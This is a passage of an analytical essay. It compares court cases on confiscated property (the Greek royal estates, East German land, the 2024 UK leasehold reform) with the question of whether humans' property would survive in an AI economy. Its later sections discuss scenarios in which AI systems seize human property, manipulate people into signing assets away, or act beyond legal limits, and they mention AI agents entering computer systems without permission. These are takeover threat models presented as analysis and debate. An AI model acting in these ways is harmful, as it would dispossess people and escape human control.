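The judges in *Karibu* did take the owners' idleness into account. They accepted a lower figure than the 2.5 per cent Parliament had originally considered, partly because owning the land was a passive investment with almost no risk. In *James* they had noted that landlords normally contributed nothing to a house's upkeep after granting the lease. Both remarks helped to justify a lower payment. But the judges considered what the landlord had done for the property, not whether he had a job or served the public in other ways.

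### A king and the landlords of East Germany

*Former King of Greece v. Greece* is a more extreme case, because the state paid nothing. Greeks had voted to abolish the monarchy in 1974, and in 1994 parliament took the royal family's three estates. The government argued that the estates had always been tied to the office of head of state, which would mean the family lost its claim to them along with the throne.

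In 2000 the Strasbourg court rejected this argument, holding that at least much of the land was the family's private property. It accepted that the taking was lawful and in the public interest, but ruled against Greece because Greece had paid no compensation and could not justify this. The deposed king was therefore entitled to some compensation, even though he had no remaining duties.

In 2002 the court awarded the former king, his sister and his aunt €13.2 million between them, less than a tenth of what they had claimed. It said a change from monarchy to republic could justify paying less than full value, and took account of tax privileges the family had enjoyed. The family did not get the estates back.

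Others received nothing from the European Court of Human Rights because they could not show that they still owned anything. *Von Maltzan v. Germany* (2005) concerned people who had lost land and businesses in the Soviet zone between 1945 and 1949, or their heirs. When Germany reunified, the government agreed not to reverse these confiscations. A 1994 law offered compensation, but usually far less than the property was then worth, and the claimants argued that this was unfair.

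The court rejected their case without reaching the fair-balance test. It held that West Germany was not responsible for what the Soviet authorities had done, and that the new German state was free to decide how far to make up for it. The applicants' hope of recovering their property did not count as a possession. Some of these families had farmed their estates for generations, but neither their usefulness nor the size of their loss was relevant to whether they had a possession.

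The king had a claim worth millions because his government took the estates while the convention bound it. The East German landlords lost their estates before the convention existed, under a government that no court could restrain, and they did not get them back when the rule of law returned.

### British freeholders in 2025

The Duke of Westminster's family kept large holdings in central London through the general decline of British estates, and Parliament has continued to make it easier for leaseholders to buy from such landlords. The Leasehold and Freehold Reform Act 2024 would considerably reduce the price they pay. The six groups of owners that challenged it included the duke's company, Grosvenor; Cadogan, which owns much of Chelsea; investment funds holding money for pensioners; and two charities.

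When a lease has 80 years or less to run, the landlord usually receives three sums: the present value of getting the house back when the lease ends, the value of the remaining ground rent, and half of the "marriage value". Marriage value is the amount by which a house with one outright owner is worth more than the lease and the freehold held separately. The 2024 Act would abolish this third payment, exclude from the calculation any annual ground rent above 0.1 per cent of the home's value, and make landlords pay their own valuation and legal costs.

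The table uses an invented house that would be worth £1 million without a lease. The lease has 40 years left and is worth £600,000, and the ground rent is fixed at £2,000 a year. The table discounts the future value of the house at 4.75 per cent, the usual rate for houses, and the rent at 6 per cent.

| Part of the price | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the house back in 40 years | £156,000 | £156,000 |
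| Ground rent | £30,000 | £15,000 |
| Half of the marriage value | £107,000 | None |
| Total | £293,000 | £171,000 |

The landlord would receive about 42 per cent less, but most of the loss is money that only this tenant would have had a reason to pay. An investor who bought the freehold would have to wait for the lease to end to get the house, so they would pay about £186,000, only £15,000 more than the landlord would receive.

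In October 2025 the High Court dismissed all six claims. It held that Parliament wanted to correct an unfair system in which people pay a large sum for something that eventually becomes worthless. It also held that the payment landlords would still receive was reasonably related to the value of what they gave up, and that the choice of reform was largely up to Parliament.

The landlords answered the charge of unfairness by arguing that if buyers pay less for a lease than for a freehold, they have already been compensated for its limited life, and the reform gives them something they did not buy. But the judges pointed to evidence that new leases often cost about as much as freeholds. The estimated difference was 1 per cent in one case and 7.1 per cent, for a 125-year lease, in another.

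This evidence is weaker than it looks, because at the same 4.75 per cent rate, the right to get a house back in 125 years is worth only about 0.3 per cent of the house's price today. Even a buyer who understood the lease perfectly would expect only a small discount for its limited length, though they might want a further discount for ground rent and other costs. But the judges only had to decide whether Parliament had a reasonable basis for thinking leases were unfairly priced, not whether they actually were.

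One witness argued that freeholders were useful because ground rents paid for services that tenants' other charges did not cover, such as finding cheaper building insurance. The judges were unconvinced, since tenants usually paid for the insurance and the landlord also wanted the building insured.

The charities had a better claim to be useful. John Lyon's Charity had given away more than £208 million since 1991, mostly to help children and young people in London, and expected to lose about £1.4 million a year. The other charity, the Portal Trust, supports the education of disadvantaged young people. The court held that Parliament did not have to treat a charity's investments differently from anyone else's, so, as with the Bishop Estate, the way the owners used their income did not protect the property it came from.

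The people who gained also did not have to be more useful than those who lost. Some leaseholders let their flats and live on the rent. The landlords argued that the Act would simply move money from one group of investors to another, but the court accepted that Parliament could reform long leases in general without checking who lived in each home.

The losses vary widely. Abacus, with about 200,000 homes, expected the reforms to cut £147 million, or about 6.5 per cent, from the value of its £2.25 billion portfolio. Grosvenor expected to lose about £168 million from the end of marriage value alone. Some funds had already suffered larger falls. The residential part of one fund, mostly retirement flats, lost 52 per cent of its value between the government's announcement of its plans in 2021 and April 2025, although the three disputed measures were not in force. Other changes in the market may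 explain part of the fall, but an owner who needs to sell can lose a good deal before any court has ruled.

Pension funds hold about half of the estimated £30 billion invested in residential freeholds, so many ordinary savers had a stake in the landlords' case, probably without knowing it. But they were not the allies Assadi's argument needs, because most people are far more likely to notice the cost of buying their freehold than a small loss in their pension fund.

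The Court of Appeal gave the landlords permission to appeal in April 2026, according to Ashfords' *Lease extensions*. Ashley Wilson's *Court of Appeal grants permission to appeal* lists Grosvenor, Cadogan and the Portal Trust among the landlords continuing, and says that permission does not mean they are likely to win. The hearing is due in April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Leasehold And Freehold Reform Act 2024*.

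The government has been consulting on the interest rates that officials will use to calculate the price. As Corcoran explains in *Leasehold Reform 2026*, the government could keep the present rates for valuing the landlord's right to get the property back, update them or choose a different approach. If the rate for houses rose from 4.75 to 5.75 per cent, the £156,000 in the example would fall to about £107,000, which would cost the landlord more than three times as much as the cap on ground rent. The landlords did not challenge the government's power to set these rates, though they could still object to the rates it chooses.

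Even if the landlords win, the Act will remain law. They have asked for a declaration that parts of it are incompatible with the convention, and British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament on that ground. Parliament would probably face strong pressure to change the Act, but it could respond as Norway did, by paying owners somewhat more while still letting leaseholders buy. India's princes won a stronger ruling over their privy purses, but it protected them for only about a year.

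## How far these cases apply to humans in an AI economy

The German princes, the Bishop Estate and London's freeholders all faced a state that wanted their property for other people. Humans living on capital in an AI economy could face the same threat from voters or a small ruling group. AI systems might also take property from humans as a group, whether or not a human government approved. A tax on large fortunes would cost a billionaire a great deal and might feed someone with no savings, but both would lose whatever they had if AI systems stopped respecting human property.

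### Taking by other humans

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), argue that Thomas Piketty was wrong about inequality in the past but will probably be right about it after full automation. Machines now need people to work with them, so when the rich build up capital, wages rise and the return on capital falls. This has limited inequality, but it no longer happens once robots can replace workers. Nearly all income then goes to owners of capital, and eventually to those who started rich, saved the most and took the right amount of risk. Trammell and Patel think a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

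They expect redistribution to become easier if democracy survives. Governments would no longer have to let people keep large incomes as an incentive to work hard. People also see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages, so a government might equalise it without making anyone fear for their other rights. East Asia's land reforms support this, since taking land from landlords there did not stop others from working and investing.

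But this reasoning is much less comforting when AI systems are the ones seizing property. If workers don't feel threatened when a government taxes away the income of idle heirs, working AIs might not feel threatened by the seizure of human property. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint, that Trammell and Patel assume property rights will last indefinitely while proposing a tax that mildly violates them. Assadi could correctly answer that a tax differs from taking everything, but a high enough tax on capital would come close.

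Unlike landlords, owners of capital can also shift it to another country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and the investor reinvests all the earnings, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. If capital earns 100 per cent, as it might in a fully automated economy, this takes about seven months. Robot factories would not need skilled workers nearby, so they could be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

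Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to agree on the tax. They admit that this may get harder, because a tax haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Mowshowitz thinks governments could make the tax work on Earth with capital controls and pressure on weaker countries, if those with real power wanted to.

Land is easier to tax because it can't move abroad, but taxing it would not raise enough. Natural resources generate no more than about 5 per cent of global income. A government can't collect more than that from their owners for long, because nobody would want to own an acre that brought in 100 a year if the tax on it were 110.

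All this assumes that voters keep control of the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they would probably lose it once governments no longer needed their labour. Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power because they can destroy things, even if nobody needs them to produce anything. They hope to find an arrangement that gives citizens enough of this power to demand a say, but not enough to destroy the world. They do not describe one, and they accept that a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress a revolution without any popular support.

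### How little most people own

Unlike landed elites, most humans own too little to live on. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), the poorer half of American households held 1.1 per cent of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in early 2026. A companion Federal Reserve series puts the share of the next 40 per cent at 11.6 per cent, so the richest tenth held about 87 per cent. The figures count pension rights separately, so workers' total stake in companies is somewhat larger.

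Wealth of all kinds is less concentrated, but still very unequal. The richest 1 per cent of American households owned 31.7 per cent of it in the third quarter of 2025, roughly as much as the bottom 90 per cent, according to CBS News. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, according to Trammell and Patel. About half of what the poorer half of Americans own is property, mostly their homes. A cheap house does not help make robots or computers, so its value may not grow with the rest of the economy.

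The world as a whole is more unequal. The richest tenth own 75 per cent of all wealth and the poorer half own 2 per cent. Fewer than 60,000 people own three times as much as the poorer half. These figures come from the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*.

Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) reports that a person in the poorer half of the world's population has about €6,500 on average. At 5 per cent a year, that would bring in €325, or less than a euro a day. Even if capital earned 100 per cent a year, the owner would have to spend the whole €6,500 return on a modest living, while richer owners doubled their capital every year.

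Most people would therefore enter an AI economy more like landless labourers than like landlords. Secure property rights would protect the little they had but would not support them. They would need someone to give them capital, as in proposals for universal basic capital, or a regular income. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could pay for this because the economy would be so rich. But people living on the revenue from such a tax would depend on the government as much as state pensioners do.

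### Landed elites and human owners compared

The table compares landed elites with humans who own enough to live on, to assess how safe those humans would be from AI systems.

| Condition | Landed elites | Human owners in an AI economy | Which way it points | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the state | Peru's lost it and then their land; Britain's lost it but kept most of their property | Humans have it now, but may lose it once states don't need workers | Safer at first, in danger later | Fairly sure about the start, unsure about later |
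| Control of force | Relied on soldiers who might change sides or go home | AI systems might do most of the fighting | Danger | Fairly sure, if armies automate |
| Producers hold property under the same rules | Japan's tenants came to; Russia's peasants did not | AIs own nothing yet | Danger now, safer if AIs become owners | Unsure |
| Producers expect to become idle | Tenants did not expect to live on rents | Newer AIs may make older ones obsolete | Safer | Very unsure |
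| Owners' assets look different from other people's | Rented fields did; British fortunes mixed with new money | Humans and AIs might own the same shares, but records would show who was human | Danger | Fairly sure |
| Producers want the assets | Peasants wanted land; most manufacturers did not need it | AIs may want land and energy | Danger | Unsure |
| Outside protectors | Some had empires, foreign courts or lenders | Humanity as a whole has none | Danger | Nearly certain |
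| Ability to leave | Irish and Kenyan sellers could take their money abroad | Few places would be out of AIs' reach | Danger | Fairly sure |

Most of the rows point towards danger. The first three probably matter most, because Peru's landowners lost their estates when the army turned against them, while Britain's kept most of their property because other powerful people wanted the same rules.

Automated forces could help or harm owners. Unlike Russia's soldiers in 1917, robot soldiers would have no villages to go home to. If they reliably obeyed the law, they could protect unpopular owners better than any human army has. If they obeyed one person, or nobody, human owners would have no sympathetic soldiers to appeal to.

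Another reason Assadi wants AIs to hold property under the same rules is that he thinks AIs without rights would be more likely to unite against humans. He compares them to slaves. In the Third Servile War, rebel slaves crucified captured Roman citizens, and in 1804 Jean-Jacques Dessalines, Haiti's first ruler after independence, ordered the killing of the French who remained there. The comparison assumes that AIs would mind being owned.

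Mixing human and AI investments would only partly protect humans. If both owned shares in the same power company, an AI that seized the power stations would hurt other AIs as well. But it could leave the stations alone and cancel only the shares that humans owned. Japan's land reform similarly treated identical fields differently depending on where their owners lived.

Outside protectors and the ability to leave are more useful against a human government than against AI systems. A rich person fleeing a wealth tax could look for another country that wants their capital. If AI systems seized the property of all humans, people could appeal only to AI systems that disagreed with the seizure.

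### Conquerors who did not share a legal system

Kenya's settlers and London's freeholders shared a legal system with the governments they dealt with. People who worry about AI more often cite conquests in which a stronger society took a weaker one's land. Assadi thinks such cases are rarer and less relevant than they seem.

Assadi argues that conquerors usually left a good deal of property alone. British rule left some Indian princes with their lands and titles, and he told AXRP that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. In a story he tells about the Mongols, the conquerors of China planned to kill the inhabitants and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese and let them keep working. Filan doubted that conquest was usually so mild, and pointed out that the Romans often enslaved people who resisted. Assadi replied that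 even the Romans did not enslave most of Gaul or take most of its land.

These examples don't show that idle owners are safe. By Assadi's own account, the Aztec royals survived because they made the country easier to run, and the Indian princes governed their states on behalf of the British. The Mongols spared the Chinese because taxing farmers was worth more than turning their land into pasture. An AI might keep humans as useful intermediaries for a while, but humans who produced nothing would have only their property to tax.

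Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which taking everything may have benefited those who took it. When Europeans arrived around 1800, the island's small population had been cut off from Australia for about 12,000 years. He says it had lost much of its technology, though historians dispute how much. The Tasmanians had no government that the settlers could negotiate with. Settlers killed many of them in scattered fighting, and the authorities moved most of the survivors to a penal settlement, where many died. Assadi describes the Tasmanians as basically extinct, though he acknowledges that women who lived with seal hunters have descendants. Many people today identify as Aboriginal Tasmanians.

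Assadi gave two reasons why the case of AIs and humans would differ from that of the settlers and the Tasmanians. Those two groups had an enormous technology gap and had never shared a system of property. Filan observed that the technology gap between AIs and humans would presumably become just as large one day. Assadi agreed, but expected humans and AIs to have shared a property system for a long time by then. His answer therefore depends almost entirely on that shared system.

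The Cherokees are a better test of it, because they had joined the American economy to a considerable extent. Thomas Jefferson's policy was to persuade American Indians to take up modern farming, after which they might need only about a tenth of their land. They would give up the rest in exchange for ploughs and training, and the government would recognise their borders. Assadi calls this a "semi-coerced sale". The Cherokees adopted the farming and set up a government much like the American one. They also had treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court held in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Settlers moved in anyway, and the government forced the Cherokees west to what is now Oklahoma.

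Assadi thinks removing the Cherokees was a mistake even for the government, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust its promises, which made later wars more costly. That may be right, but it did not help the Cherokees. His argument for AI property rights assumes that AIs would pursue their goals rationally. He attributes the removal to Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's failure to police its own settlers. Filan concluded instead that property rights are hard to restore once broken. When Assadi suggested that the United States should have stopped the settlers, Filan replied that it could hardly have policed its own president.

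White Americans do not seem to have concluded that their own farms were at risk, because they expected the government to take land only from Indians. The Cherokees were not idle or outside the law, so their case suggests that neither usefulness nor a shared legal system reliably protects owners when a strong group wants their land and sees them as different.

### Whether human titles would mean anything to superintelligent AIs

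Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the discussion takes human law too seriously. In a remark Mowshowitz quotes, he compares expecting superintelligent AIs to respect human property with writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a fuller argument in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a single AI might well take control, in which case it would have nobody to share rules with. Even if there were many AIs, they could respect each other's property without respecting ours, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief, or stop doing business with him, because he takes eggs from a hen. AIs might also be able to judge who was trustworthy by inspecting each other's minds, or by redesigning themselves to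 be easier to check, so they would not have to rely on how others had treated humans.

They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running across a board of written options. They can't say when or how this would end, but they expect the humans in the city to eventually hold almost all the real power. They think an economy in which humans owned most things and AIs did everything would be similarly unstable.

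*On Owning Galaxies* adds that an AI might not need to break the law to take people's property. An AI much cleverer than the people it trades with could persuade them to sign their property away in valid contracts. Some proposals for universal basic capital restrict the sale of assets, which would help prevent this, but only if the AIs respected the restrictions.

Assadi replies that AIs would join the economy gradually, while they still needed humans, rather than arrive from outside like the settlers in Tasmania. They would therefore have a stake in human law by the time they could take everything. The mice, by contrast, never had anything to offer the people in their city, and no one's business depended on the mice keeping their titles.

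A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* gives a different reason to expect continuity. If companies manage to train AIs to serve users and obey the law, and those AIs become superintelligent, the existing economy may carry on because nobody has the time or power to replace it. Another commenter suspects that whatever committee oversaw the AIs would become a new ruling class and push the shareholders aside. The first commenter's scenario also requires the training to work, so it doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry about AIs that don't care what humans want.

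Assadi's reply does address such AIs, but AIs with a stake in property need not have a stake in human property. The AIs in Yudkowsky's argument would still have to divide up what they took and trust each other not to take property from other AIs later. Imperfectly honest AIs might find that too risky and leave human property alone, but AIs that could read each other's intentions could probably manage it. Assadi doubts that AIs will be able to read each other's intentions, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the benefits would be large enough to make AIs redesign themselves so that they could. Much of the disagreement is about whether AIs will have this ability, which no historical case can settle.

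### Whether AIs can own property in 2026

No country or American state appears to let an AI system own property in its own right. A draft law in Delaware comes close. Delaware's Secretary of State and the head of the company Norm Ai announced it in July (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez 2026). It would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" that could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, with an AI agent as manager and no human directors or staff. But according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the company would still need a "member", which could be a human or another company. The member would put in the capital and be broadly like a shareholder. Delaware's legislature does not return until January 2027.

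The AI would therefore control property without benefiting from it. If someone confiscated the company, the member would lose money, but the AI would have no savings to lose. Critics of the draft are more concerned about who would pay for any harm. WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* quotes one law professor calling the draft "a solution in search of a problem".

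Argentina's government has gone further and sent its Congress a bill to allow companies that AI agents could own and run without any shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). A human would still be liable for the debts. An AI that owned such a company might have something to lose, as Assadi wants.

Other legislatures are moving in the opposite direction. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). A bill in Ohio would ban AI systems from owning property (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025).

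Such bans would slow dilution by preventing AIs from building up their own wealth. They would also draw the sharp legal line between humans and AIs that Hanson and Assadi warn against. AI agents entered other organizations' computer systems without permission several times in 2026. These incidents show that present systems do not reliably respect legal limits, but they are weak evidence of how AIs would behave if they had property to lose.

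### Evidence that could decide between the views

Researchers could test part of Assadi's argument before AIs own anything valuable. They could let AI agents earn and save in a simulated economy, then have the savings of an agent that had stopped working confiscated. If the other agents invested less or punished whoever took the savings, that would support Assadi. If they reacted only when a working agent lost its savings, that would support Filan. The test could then be repeated with an idle human as the victim. A much weaker reaction would suggest that human owners' property is less secure, though later AIs might behave differently.

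Suppose a government starts confiscating large fortunes. If it spares owners who run companies or pay for hospitals, but takes from equally rich heirs who do neither, that would support Tawney's view. If it takes from anyone rich enough to finance its opponents, but spares idle heirs who support it, that would support Albertus's. We could also test Albertus's theory by watching governments that come to rely on AI companies for revenue and on machines for defence. If they treat human owners worse than other governments do, but only after this change, the change is a likely reason.

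Dilution doesn't require seizure, and something like it may already be happening among humans. American households between the middle and the top tenth held 21.2 per cent of shares and mutual funds in mid-2002, nearly twice their share now. Their share fell without confiscation, though some of these households may have sold shares or moved money into pensions. Trammell and Patel note that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 per cent since 2000, and small investors can seldom buy into such firms. If AI companies stay private while they grow fastest, most savers will miss much of the new wealth even if every government respects their property.

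Yudkowsky's objection would gain support if AI agents stole from humans but not from other AIs when they could do so unobserved. If they stole from both, the problem would be different, because there would be no stable property system for humans to join.
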